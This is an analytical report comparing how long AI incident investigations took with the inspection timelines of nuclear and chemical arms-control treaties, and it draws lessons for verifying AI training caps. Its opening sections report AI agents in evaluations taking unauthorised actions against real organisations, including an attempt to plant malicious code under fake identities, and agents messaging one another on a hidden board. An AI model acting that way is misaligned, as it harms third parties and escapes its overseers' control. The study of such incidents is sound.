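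The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident on a smaller scale. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. The worst was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project using invented identities. Security staff received an alert on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates AISI's public report to 4 August, a week later. A 35-page technical report accompanied it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

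Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations.

| Investigation | Waiting for access | Reading and testing | Company review | Still open on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
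| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | 9 days after OpenAI identified its agents, then 6 between visits | 10 days | 10 days | How training produced the behaviour |
| AISI on its own tests | None | 7 days, including writing and notifying those affected | No separate stage known | Whether the agents knew that their targets were real |
| Anthropic on its own tests | None | 7 days, including writing and notifying those affected | Internal | The models' reasons, which Anthropic was still analysing a month later |

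The two bodies that investigated themselves published after a week. They had their own records and didn't have to negotiate with anyone else. A week is a reasonable estimate of the time needed for a first account when access is complete, but not for a finding that others will accept, because an organisation investigating itself isn't independent. AISI evidently recognised this, since it planned to have METR review the incident and was still working out the scope of that review when it published.

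In two earlier cases, outsiders examined Anthropic's safety work before anything had gone wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, to find weaknesses. In the same period, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted version dated 11 February, received a revised one on 3 March and published its review on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the first version.

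The investigation at OpenAI took almost exactly as long, although the amount of material was very different. In both cases the company supplied a new version or a new dataset partway through, and the reviewers had to recheck their conclusions. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the view that the length of an investigation depends at least as much on the number of exchanges between the company and the reviewers as on the number of pages.

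### What companies had not noticed

All these durations start after somebody has noticed a problem. The time before that was often longer.

The agents at OpenAI left their first message for one another on 12 May, during a training run. An internal team saw some of this activity about two weeks later. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board. They linked it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package store had failed, staff found that an intruder had gained full control of it. They took it offline and closed the gaps they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, 69 days after the first message.

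Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. The company had the data all along, but different people had seen different parts of it. An outside inspector with access to the alerts could have asked about the message board on 27 June, while one who read only the reports that reached senior management would have learned nothing from them before 19 July.

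Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of the three breaches, which happened in April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either. AISI needed three days at most, but it was lucky that the agent had used the anonymity network Tor, which general security software checks for. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran.

These delays matter for treaties because an honest host can only declare what it knows. In its response to the incident, for example, OpenAI had recorded all work with the family of internal research models as shut down by 23 July. On 29 July, it found one more checkpoint from the family still in use and shut that down as well. A declaration signed on 23 July would have been inaccurate, even if the company had signed it honestly and with a large part of its staff working on the problem.

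A training run on 100,000 chips is much harder to overlook than one little-used checkpoint. But that many chips can perform 10^24 operations in only seven hours, so a research team at a large developer could exceed a limit of that size without anyone at headquarters realising. Under a strict cap, the host would need time to search its own records before it could submit an accurate declaration. The summer's cases suggest that this search would take weeks, at least the first time, and adding inspectors would not make it faster.

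### Permanent access and legal powers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company continuously instead of arriving after an incident. Anthropic has also said it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to setting the pace of AI development.

In the OpenAI investigation, the investigators published 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. Embedded evaluators with a right to publish could have cut that to as few as 12. Evaluators already in the building with standing access to complete records could have avoided the nine days before the agreement and the six days spent arranging further data and visits, leaving 22 days. A right to publish without the company's approval could have saved up to ten more. A commitment to embedded evaluators that leaves publication to the company would therefore give up much of the benefit.

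Embedding evaluators would do less to shorten a delay like the 69 days before OpenAI understood what was happening. Its own staff had found the message board in June and thought the test could continue. An embedded evaluator might have disagreed, but this would have made a difference only if the evaluator received security alerts and could take an objection to someone with the authority to stop the test. Evaluators who spend years among the people they assess may also become less willing to embarrass them. International inspectors usually rotate for this reason, and companies could rotate evaluators too, though newcomers would need training.

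Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to developers of general-purpose models, and it can investigate these companies without their consent. It can demand documents and information. If these are not sufficient, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. The Act sets no standard response time, and each request states its own deadline. A company that fails to comply or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before sending a request, the Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which could delay the investigation.

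The Act also comes close to requiring developers to declare training runs. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that criterion or learning that it will. The Act does not cap the size of the run. To check a declared total, the Commission would have to ask for the training records as well as access to the model, since testing a finished model does not reveal how much computing went into it. It would then have to do the same work as any other verifier, including re-running samples of the training. The Commission would have no deadline for reaching a conclusion, although the company would have one for its answer.

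## Time limits written into arms-control treaties

Arms-control treaties often set deadlines for both inspectors and the host. They fix how much warning the host receives, how soon inspectors reach the site, how long they may stay and when they must report. Nearly all of this time is procedural delay that governments negotiated in advance to avoid disputes when inspectors arrive.

The *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* (INF Treaty, 1987) banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START (2010) limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access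 than the agency's ordinary agreements do. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) would let inspectors search for traces of a secret nuclear explosion.

| Rules | Minimum notice | Arrival | Time on site | Quota per year | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, short-notice inspections | 16 hours before landing | At the site within 9 hours of naming it | 24 hours, plus 8 by agreement | 20, later 15, then 10 | At the site, within 4 hours |
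| New START | 32 hours before landing | At the site within 24 hours of naming it | About a day | 18 | At the site |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | 12 hours before landing | At the perimeter within 36 hours of landing, inside within 108 | 84 hours, longer by agreement | None | Preliminary 72 hours after the team's return, final after 30 days |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already at the site | At the announced time | No fixed limit | None | On activities within 60 days, conclusions once a year |
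| Test-ban treaty | 24 hours before landing | In the country within 6 days of the request | 60 days, plus up to 70 more | None | Progress report 25 days after approval |

Only the Additional Protocol is still in regular use. INF inspections ended in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No country had demanded a challenge inspection by mid-2002, as Tucker noted in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), and none appears to have done so since. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so its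 inspectors have only held exercises. No real inspection has therefore tested the time limits in the third and fifth rows.

Time on site varies widely, mostly because the tasks differ. A missile inspector counts objects at a known base, while a test-ban inspector may have to search up to 1,000 square kilometres for where a bomb went off. Radioactive gases from an underground explosion can also take weeks to seep to the surface. Much of that time is inherent delay, which a larger team could not shorten.

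### A New START inspection hour by hour

New START allowed ten Type One inspections a year, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight Type Two inspections a year, at places with only non-deployed weapons. The next table shows an American team's Type One inspection of a Russian missile base, with each side using all the time the treaty allowed.

| Hours after landing | What happens |
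|---|---|
| −32 | The United States announces that a team is coming, but not where it will go |
| 0 | The team lands at an agreed airport, where Russian escorts meet it and examine its equipment |
| 4 | The team leader names the type of inspection and the base |
| 5 | Russia stops moving missiles in or out of the parts of the base under inspection |
| 28 | The team reaches the base, and Russian officers brief it on how many missiles are there and how many warheads each one carries |
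| From about 29 | The inspectors choose one missile, count its warheads and read the identifiers of non-deployed missiles |
| About 53 | The team writes its report, then leaves or goes on to another base |

About three and a half days pass between the announcement and the end of the inspection, and the inspection takes one of those days. Four hours after the team lands, the host learns which base it will visit, and then has one hour before it must stop moving missiles. At the rate assumed earlier for emptying a data centre, 100 racks a day, a host could remove about four racks, or 300 chips, in that hour.

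A day was enough partly because the inspectors had so little to find out. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the inspectors were told at the briefing that their chosen missile carried three warheads and they counted four, they had found a discrepancy without needing to know how a warhead worked or what the base was for.

The inspectors also had most of the information before they arrived. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017), the two countries kept a database of their weapons and updated it every six months. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required each country to put a permanent identifier on every missile and heavy bomber, and to supply scale diagrams of every site.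 Inspectors could compare the identifiers they read with a list they already had.

The same annex settled many details that could otherwise cause arguments during an inspection, including who paid for servicing the aircraft and the page size of site diagrams. It also allowed a team to inspect one base after another without returning to the airport. The host then had 24 hours to bring the team to the next site. A similar rule would save a lot of travel for a verifier inspecting ten data centres.

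Finally, each inspection was one of a series. If a tenth of all missiles carried more warheads than declared, checking one missile at random would have a 10% chance of revealing this, checking ten in a year a 65% chance, and checking thirty over three years a 96% chance. The verifier therefore needed years to become confident in its finding, although no inspection lasted much more than a day.

The number of visits can fall if each one covers more. New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, the earlier treaty on long-range weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that a Type One visit under New START combined two kinds of inspection that START I had kept separate, and that Russia had far fewer sites by then.

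The closest AI equivalent is a data centre with its chips switched off. The inspection of 2,995 chips described earlier took about eleven days, including three spent reconciling lists. Updates every six months, notice of every delivery and agreed rules for recording repairs could remove much of that work. These measures would help less with a training run, where inspectors have to check computations as well as count objects.

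### The first inspections under a new treaty

The verifier has to check the first declaration before it can sample later changes to it. The INF Treaty set aside a special period for this. Each country supplied updated data within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988, and the other had until day 90 to complete its "baseline" inspections of the listed missile bases and support sites. The two countries carried out these inspections that summer, over about two months.

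Each side could conduct up to ten baseline inspections at once. If a team needed three days for each, including travel, ten teams could complete 200 inspections in the 60 days. One team would need 600 days. Governments avoided this procedural delay by assembling enough people beforehand. They exchanged lists of up to 200 inspectors within a day of the treaty's entry into force, and each had 20 days to object to names on the other's list.

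The 90 days also exclude much of the preparation. The first declaration described the missiles both sides possessed on 1 November 1987, more than a month before they signed the treaty, and the baseline period ended almost nine months after signature. An AI treaty that copied the 90 days without the earlier work would probably fail at the first data exchange, because companies can struggle to establish even which of their own models are still running.

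New START had no separate baseline round. According to Defence IQ, a defence trade site, Russia and the United States exchanged databases by day 45 of the treaty, showed each other any new types of weapon by day 60, and could begin inspections on day 60. At 18 inspections a year, a verifier would need two years to visit each of 36 sites once. The two countries could accept this slower start because they had already inspected each other's long-range weapons for years under START I. The first treaty on AI training would have no such history, so the INF model suits it better.

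The INF Treaty also allowed up to 30 inspectors to monitor the gates of one missile factory in each country, Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, around the clock for 13 years. They could weigh and measure any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. The host had to make it possible to install the permanent equipment within six months. Similar monitoring at chip factories would give the verifier a reliable count of new chips, though chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

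### Challenge inspections and managed access

New START inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list. Challenge inspections can also take place at undeclared sites, and their rules allow more time largely so that the inspected country can protect anything there unrelated to the treaty.

A country that suspects another of violating the chemical weapons ban sends its inspection request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection would need votes from at least 30 of the 51 council members, who would have 96 hours to decide. A host country with a few allies on the council could therefore delay or prevent a test-ban inspection more easily.

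The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the host and the inspectors up to 24 hours at the airport to agree on the perimeter of the site. If they fail, the host takes the team to a perimeter of its own choosing, which must include everything the other side asked for, and they have another 72 hours to agree there. The host must provide some access inside the perimeter within 108 hours of the team's landing. The wait can therefore last four and a half days, longer than the three and a half days allowed for the inspection.

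For some declared facilities, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and let it in after a briefing and discussion lasting at most three hours. The maximum wait falls from 108 hours to 27 because the two sides have already agreed on the boundaries and know what is inside. This is a strong argument for negotiating the AI inspection rules for each large data centre before anyone suspects it of a violation.

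Tucker's volume reports on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries discussed a challenge inspection of a chemical complex in a fictional country. In their scenario, the United States requests the inspection at 7.45 a.m. on 1 July. Flights are full, so only four of the 30 inspectors arrive the next afternoon, and the host won't let them leave the airport until the rest have arrived and it has examined their equipment. The inspectors reach the perimeter 33 hours after the first landing. The host then makes them wait outside until exactly 108 hours have passed.

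The inspection ends on the afternoon of 10 July, nine and a half days after the request. By then the host has sent all the workers home, and the inspectors have lost time because nobody could find the keys to several buildings. They see five of the 15 rooms in a laboratory building, chosen at random, but may not enter a high-security area or take samples from drums of apparent waste. They leave with unresolved questions, and the host declares itself innocent. The host has followed the rules closely enough to claim that it cooperated, while treating the latest permitted time for access as the normal one. Treaty negotiators should expect hosts to treat any maximum time limit this way.

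Random access to a third of the rooms gives inspectors only a one-in-three chance of seeing any particular room. This may deter a host that uses many rooms for forbidden work, but a host that needs only one can take the risk. The annex therefore also requires the host to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it withholds is harmless, for example by partly lifting a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

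In trial inspections of its own government sites, Britain found that it could allow some access to every building, however sensitive, if staff prepared the site carefully. It also found that inspectors became suspicious when staff were too helpful, because they felt they were being led. But these trials, like those in other countries, used teams of only about ten people. The workshop assumed in its scenario that a large site would need three times as many.

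Some of these protections would ruin an inspection of AI training. The host may log off computer systems and cover electronic equipment. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the tanks, pipes and residues, but at a data centre the computers hold most of the evidence. A better model is the rule that lets the host limit the analysis of a chemical sample to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. The trusted cluster described earlier similarly reports only whether a segment of training passed.

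The timing would also need to change. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, and it doesn't have to start recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after the landing. At 100 racks a day, it could remove 7,200 chips in those 24 hours without having to record the vehicles that carried them. Even after the inspectors take over the gates, they aren't allowed to search people or private cars on the way out, and a car can hold several servers. A host could also delete its checkpoints and logs within minutes of receiving the request, whereas traces of nerve agents are much harder to remove. An AI treaty would have to require hosts to preserve records at all times, preferably by giving the verifier fingerprints of the records as they are made.

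### Deadlines based on how fast a breach can succeed

The IAEA decides how often to check nuclear material by estimating how long a state would need to turn each type into the metal parts of a bomb. It uses that estimate to set a "timeliness goal" for detecting that enough material for one bomb is missing. For plutonium, that amount is 8 kilograms.

| Material | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
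|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | About a week for metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds | One month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three months to a year | One year |

These are goals for the inspectors, and they set no deadline for the IAEA's separate final judgement on the whole country. They also do not guarantee that inspectors will detect a diversion before the state finishes making weapon parts. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts three weeks before the next monthly inspection. The goals are useful because they concentrate inspections on the most dangerous material and let inspectors visit a store of natural uranium much less often.

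An equivalent for AI would have to measure how long a host needs to get from what it may lawfully have to a forbidden model. Let L be the number of operations in the smallest forbidden run, d the operations already done in the host's most advanced checkpoint, N the number of chips that could train together and v the number of useful operations each performs per second. The time is

t = (L − d) / (N × v).

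As found earlier, a host with 100,000 chips and no head start would need seven hours to reach the draft agreement's limit and about four months to complete a run like GPT-6 Astra's. If the host already has a checkpoint that is 90% complete, the four months fall to 12 days. Stored checkpoints are somewhat like separated plutonium, since most of the work has already been done. The verifier would have to know about them as well as the chips, and measure how quickly the host could switch sealed chips back on and connect them.

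If a visit and a decision take two months, as assumed earlier, the timeliness goal for a four-month run could be at most two months. A seven-hour run is too short for any goal based on inspections.

AI training gets easier every year, unlike working with plutonium. At the yearly halving assumed earlier, the four months would shrink to one within two years. The verifier would therefore need to revise its timeliness goals regularly, using evidence about the best training methods, which companies keep secret. If the goals were in the treaty's main text, governments would have to renegotiate them each time, so it would be better to let a technical body change them.

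### Three inspections or seven

Governments sometimes set the number of inspections by political judgement instead of working out how many they need. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The negotiations on a full ban failed, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

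How much seven inspections improve on three depends on how many unexplained tremors seismologists can rule out. Suppose one of 100 unexplained tremors in a year is a nuclear test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 3% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven, so neither number is much use. If better instruments reduce the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances rise to 30% and 70%. The governments could have gained more from better seismology than from four extra inspections, although they still disagreed about the inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

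Inspections were scarce because they could also be used for spying. Daley applies this to an imagined agreement between the United States and China that requires both to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. A monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of use to confirm that a run stayed below a threshold. The same information could show how fast the other country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military.

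Daley argues that better technology may not solve this. A sensor can reveal less than a visiting inspector, but the AI systems that search the records for violations can also search them for secrets. A series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could keep the data to analyze later with more capable systems. Restricting the data leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand further inspections. Daley concludes that progress on one of these problems can make another worse.

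The argument is convincing for records that cover everything a data centre does, but weaker for single checks. If a trusted cluster reports only a pass or a failure for each of 299 segments of training, the results contain at most 299 bits, about as much data as 37 letters of text. The rest of the system would reveal more, including the dates of runs and the number of chips in use. Daley asks for monitoring that lets the host verify what the other side has collected, kept and passed on, but considers this unproven against a hostile state. A switched-off data centre avoids most of the difficulty because it has no current work to expose.

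Hosts that fear exposure will insist on a quota of inspections, which can lengthen the time needed to reach a conclusion. If a treaty allowed 18 inspections a year and each could re-run only one segment, a verifier would need more than 16 years to check 299 segments. AI treaties should therefore limit what each check reveals and apply any quota to visits, with many samples allowed per visit. Governments that bargain over a single number, as they did in 1963, could easily agree on one too low to allow a reliable conclusion.

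### Preparing before the treaty

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how verification worked in more than fifty years of nuclear agreements and what this implies for rules on AI that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker expects the foreseeable problems of verifying such rules to be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed successfully, provided certain preparations are made. Without these preparations, the problems could be considerably harder.

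The technical part of these preparations is to develop affordable and secure ways for inspectors with access to chips to check what the chips have done without exposing private information. For the institutional part, Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

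The missile treaties support this advice. The INF baseline inspections could start on day 30 only because declarations and procedures were ready, and New START could build on what START I had established. An early AI system might consist of a chip registry, a few trial inspections at data centres whose owners volunteer, and an agreed list of inspectors. It would show how many discrepancies an honest registry contains and how long companies take to explain them, which are among the largest unknowns in the estimates for AI, though it would not by itself verify a cap on training. Governments could learn this before agreeing on any limit, while missing a deadline would still have few consequences for them.

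## Nuclear inspections in South Africa and Libya

South Africa and Libya both gave up secret nuclear weapons programmes and opened their sites to the IAEA. Both granted almost every request for access, so their cases give some idea of how long verification takes without obstruction. In South Africa, inspectors had findings on the main questions after two years, but the agency took another 17 years to conclude formally that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. In Libya, the IAEA took almost five years to settle its questions about the past programme.

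### South Africa from 1991 to 2012

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh. In February 1990 its president ordered the state arms company, Armscor, to dismantle them. By 6 September 1991, workers had melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. Ten days later South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect. It required the country to declare all its nuclear material for inspection by the IAEA, but not to disclose what it had used the uranium for.

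The dates up to 1993 come from the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), and the last two come from Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Kelley was the IAEA's weapons engineer in South Africa and later one of two weapons inspectors in Libya.

| Date | Event | Time since the safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two months before |
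| 16 September 1991 | The safeguards agreement takes effect | 0 |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa submits its initial inventory | 6 weeks |
| November 1991 | Inspections begin | About 2 months |
| 4 September 1992 | The IAEA reports no evidence of anything missing, but the uranium accounts don't balance | 12 months |
| 24 March 1993 | The president discloses the former weapons programme | 18 months |
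| 9 September 1993 | The IAEA finds the evidence consistent with the declared programme | 24 months |
| 2010 | The IAEA concludes for the first time that all nuclear material is in peaceful use | 19 years |
| 2012 | Inspectors finish characterising some of the highly enriched waste | About 21 years |

In a resolution of September 1991, the member states of the IAEA (1991) asked for a check on whether the inventory was complete and a report to their next annual conference. The team therefore had to make its first report after a year, whether or not it had explained everything.

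That first report also shows that a host can cooperate with inspectors and still withhold important facts. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team saw every place it asked to see. One was Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, where inspectors found a metal building that their hosts described as a store and workshop. They took samples and found no evidence of nuclear tests. The following year they learned that South Africa had dug two shafts at the site for underground nuclear tests but never used them.

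Even so, the inventory of highly enriched uranium was apparently complete, because it included the metal from the bombs. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, in which PNNL, an American research laboratory, recorded the recollections of former IAEA staff, the head of the team says the inventory listed far too much uranium to explain as fuel for the country's research reactor. He says the agency would have had to raise the matter itself if South Africa had not disclosed the programme.

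### Reconstructing past production

An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount of enriched uranium and a large amount of depleted uranium. The enriched part contains more uranium-235, the form needed for the South African bombs. South Africa's pilot plant made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, except for a break of almost two years due to technical problems. Inspectors had to find out whether the plant could have produced more highly enriched uranium than South Africa declared.

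The team began with the pilot plant's operating records, which South Africa offered. It considered these insufficient and also obtained accounts, electricity readings, data on imports and the records of a second, larger plant. Safeguards agreements require countries to keep records for only five years, but many of the South African ones went back to the mid-1970s. Without them, the team would have been like a verifier checking a training run with missing logs.

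The records could have been forgeries, so the team took samples of the originals and asked agencies in several countries, including the FBI, to date the paper and ink. The former staff interviewed by PNNL said the results all agreed. One inspector had never doubted the records, because he thought nobody could fake the personal habits of the people who kept them.

The team then reconstructed fifteen years of operation with hand calculators. It checked random entries from the whole period and closely studied the times when output rose or fell. It estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made from the electricity use, the equipment in service and the operating settings. Electricity data existed only from 1980, so the team had to check the earliest production from other records. It also interviewed staff and measured many samples of enriched and depleted uranium.

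The waste took the longest to check. Thousands of drums of depleted uranium, used filters and scrap stood on a hill. To sample them properly, inspectors sometimes had to reach the last drum in the last row, and there were cobras and pythons among the drums. A rough estimate was enough for the uranium accounts in 1993. Work on the most difficult waste continued for years after that, but Kelley calls this an accounting problem that gave no reason to fear a revival of the weapons programme.

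Much of the first two years was probably procedural delay. Kelley estimates that the work on uranium production and use took hundreds of person-days. If it took 500, five inspectors could have finished in 100 working days, or about five months. But the IAEA scheduled its missions a month apart, and some of the same people were also inspecting Iraq and North Korea.

### Why the uranium did not balance

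The uranium-235 that enters a plant has to come out again or remain somewhere inside. Inspectors therefore compare the two sides of this equation:

F × x_F = P × x_P + W × x_W + losses

F, P and W are the masses of the uranium fed in, the enriched product and the depleted remainder, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding material. If the right side is too small, the host may have hidden some of the product, or a measurement may be wrong.

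Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 347 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 312 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 399 kilograms are in 99.7 tonnes of depleted uranium, at a concentration of 0.40%. A 1% error in measuring the product changes the uranium-235 balance by only 3 kilograms. But if the average concentration in the depleted uranium is really 0.37%, the balance changes by 30 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, so a small error in measuring the depleted uranium could hide that amount, or make an honest host appear to have hidden it.

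The South African plants had measured their depleted uranium poorly because it was worth little. The pilot plant had no formal programme to control the quality of these measurements. Managers had also been unwilling to interrupt production to drain equipment or move material to where staff could measure it. They lacked suitable instruments to measure the uranium left inside the equipment.

In September 1992 the team's calculations showed discrepancies at both plants. Over the next year, team members made four more visits and rechecked records from particular periods of operation and shutdown. The Atomic Energy Corporation also supplied technical reports on chemical losses specific to its process. These clarifications substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant, and the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the output matched the uranium fed in. It gave lower priority to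 the second plant, which was designed to make low-enriched reactor fuel, and left that discrepancy unresolved.

Neither report states how large the discrepancies were, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining uncertainty exceeded the amount needed for one bomb. The judgement is still fairly convincing because the estimate of the plant's capacity came from different records and agreed with the declaration. To hide some of the product, a host would have had to falsify both the uranium accounts and the operating history.

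The inspectors' trust in their hosts may have contributed too. The former staff recall that transparency made it easier to accept certain things. Cooperation is a reason to start with less suspicion, but it doesn't make the old measurements any better, and South Africa had cooperated in 1992 without mentioning its bombs.

The accounts for AI chips would have a similar weakness. Developers have good reason to keep careful records of their most valuable training runs, but perhaps not of small experiments and failed starts. Under a strict cap, even small errors in the logs for such work could hide a forbidden run.

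### The former weapons sites

Two members of the IAEA team happened to be in South Africa when the president disclosed the weapons programme on 24 March 1993, and they visited some of the main facilities the next day. The team returned for three longer visits totalling 27 days, and the agency reported its findings on 9 September, 169 days after the announcement. Kelley estimates that the specialist work on the weapons themselves took about 30 person-days in the field.

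To check that all the bomb uranium had come back, inspectors compared Armscor's records of each delivery and return with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation. They also compared the identification numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks that listed each bomb's parts and with handwritten lists from the dismantling. According to the former head of the team, he and a colleague who could read Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault cross-checking these papers.

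The team also visited the factories, laboratories, storage vaults and explosives ranges, including some that were not on South Africa's list. At Vastrap, South African workers filled the two test shafts with sand and concrete while inspectors watched. South Africa kept two subjects off limits, its foreign suppliers and its military delivery systems, but Kelley writes that inspectors still resolved the case.

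Inspectors could not answer some questions well because the evidence was gone. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experimental devices, and officials had destroyed most of the secret documents in the week before the announcement. Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is to keep the evidence until somebody has analysed it thoroughly.

But bomb drawings are dangerous to keep. The team recommended preserving the remaining archive for three months in case of further questions and then destroying it. The same compromise would suit a forbidden AI model. Its checkpoints could stay under joint seal until the verifier had finished and then be deleted.

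In the late 1990s, the IAEA lost its files on the daily inspection work in South Africa. According to Kelley, it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. As a result, it would now be hard to repeat the check behind the 1993 findings.

### Libya from 2003 to 2008

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it had been working on undeclared nuclear capabilities. It had bought equipment for enriching uranium from a secret supply network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and had also received documents on how to build a bomb. Within ten days it agreed to follow the Additional Protocol without waiting for it to enter into force.

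The early work went quickly. Kelley and a French colleague had one day to study the bomb drawings and list from them the machines and explosives Libya would have needed. They visited about 20 facilities and spent about 30 person-days in the field. The United States removed the centrifuges, which enrich uranium, over a few months in 2004. That ended the immediate danger but did not establish whether Libya had declared everything.

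By 30 August 2004, eight months after the announcement, the IAEA had narrowed its doubts to a list of specific issues. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports their outcomes.

| Question open in August 2004 | Evidence obtained later | Position in September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Why was there enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment? | Centrifuge parts from Pakistan, received in May 2005 | It came from foreign equipment, as Libya had claimed |
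| Where did two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride come from? | A comparison of impurities with other samples, and information on its transport | Route known, origin unknown |
| Who supplied uranium compounds for laboratory use? | A company name from Libya in 2005, and falsified labels | Origin unknown |
| How far had the centrifuge programme gone, and who had helped? | Interviews with network members, shipping papers and further details from Libya | No contradiction found, but some documents missing |
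| Had Libya worked on a bomb? | Visits to military institutes and interviews with staff | No sign of such work |

The traces of enriched uranium were especially important because Libya said it had never enriched any. Libya said the equipment had arrived contaminated. To test this, inspectors needed similar equipment from the supplier, which they received 17 months after Libya's announcement. Investigators of AI training could face the same difficulty if they found a powerful model on a host's computers and the host said it had come from abroad. They would want to compare it with the alleged developer's checkpoints, but the developer might be in a country that had not joined the agreement.

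Most of the other open questions also required investigation abroad. The network had bought parts and equipment in 13 countries, and its intermediaries kept manufacturers and customers apart. The IAEA traced some engineers who had worked in 1986 on designs that later reached Libya. They remembered that the project was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but they had never known who the customer was.

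The history Libya gave the IAEA in December 2003 was also incomplete. It left out Libya's early contacts with Khan, which began in January 1984. Inspectors learned of these contacts from members of Khan's network in early 2007, and Libya then supplied more details. Libya said it had lost many of the documents in repeated reorganisations of its nuclear authorities. That may be true, but the gap in its history lasted more than three years despite its declared policy of full transparency.

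Assessments of Libya's cooperation differ. The IAEA reports that Libya gave prompt and unrestricted access, beyond what its agreements required. Kelley also describes good access to sites, but says that Libya never provided the political documents inspectors asked for, apparently to protect officials from evidence of corruption, and that it stopped cooperating soon after other countries lifted their sanctions. The two accounts partly concern different things, since inspectors can have access to a site without getting the documents that explain what happened there. Kelley's account gives verifiers a reason to collect important records before the host receives its reward.

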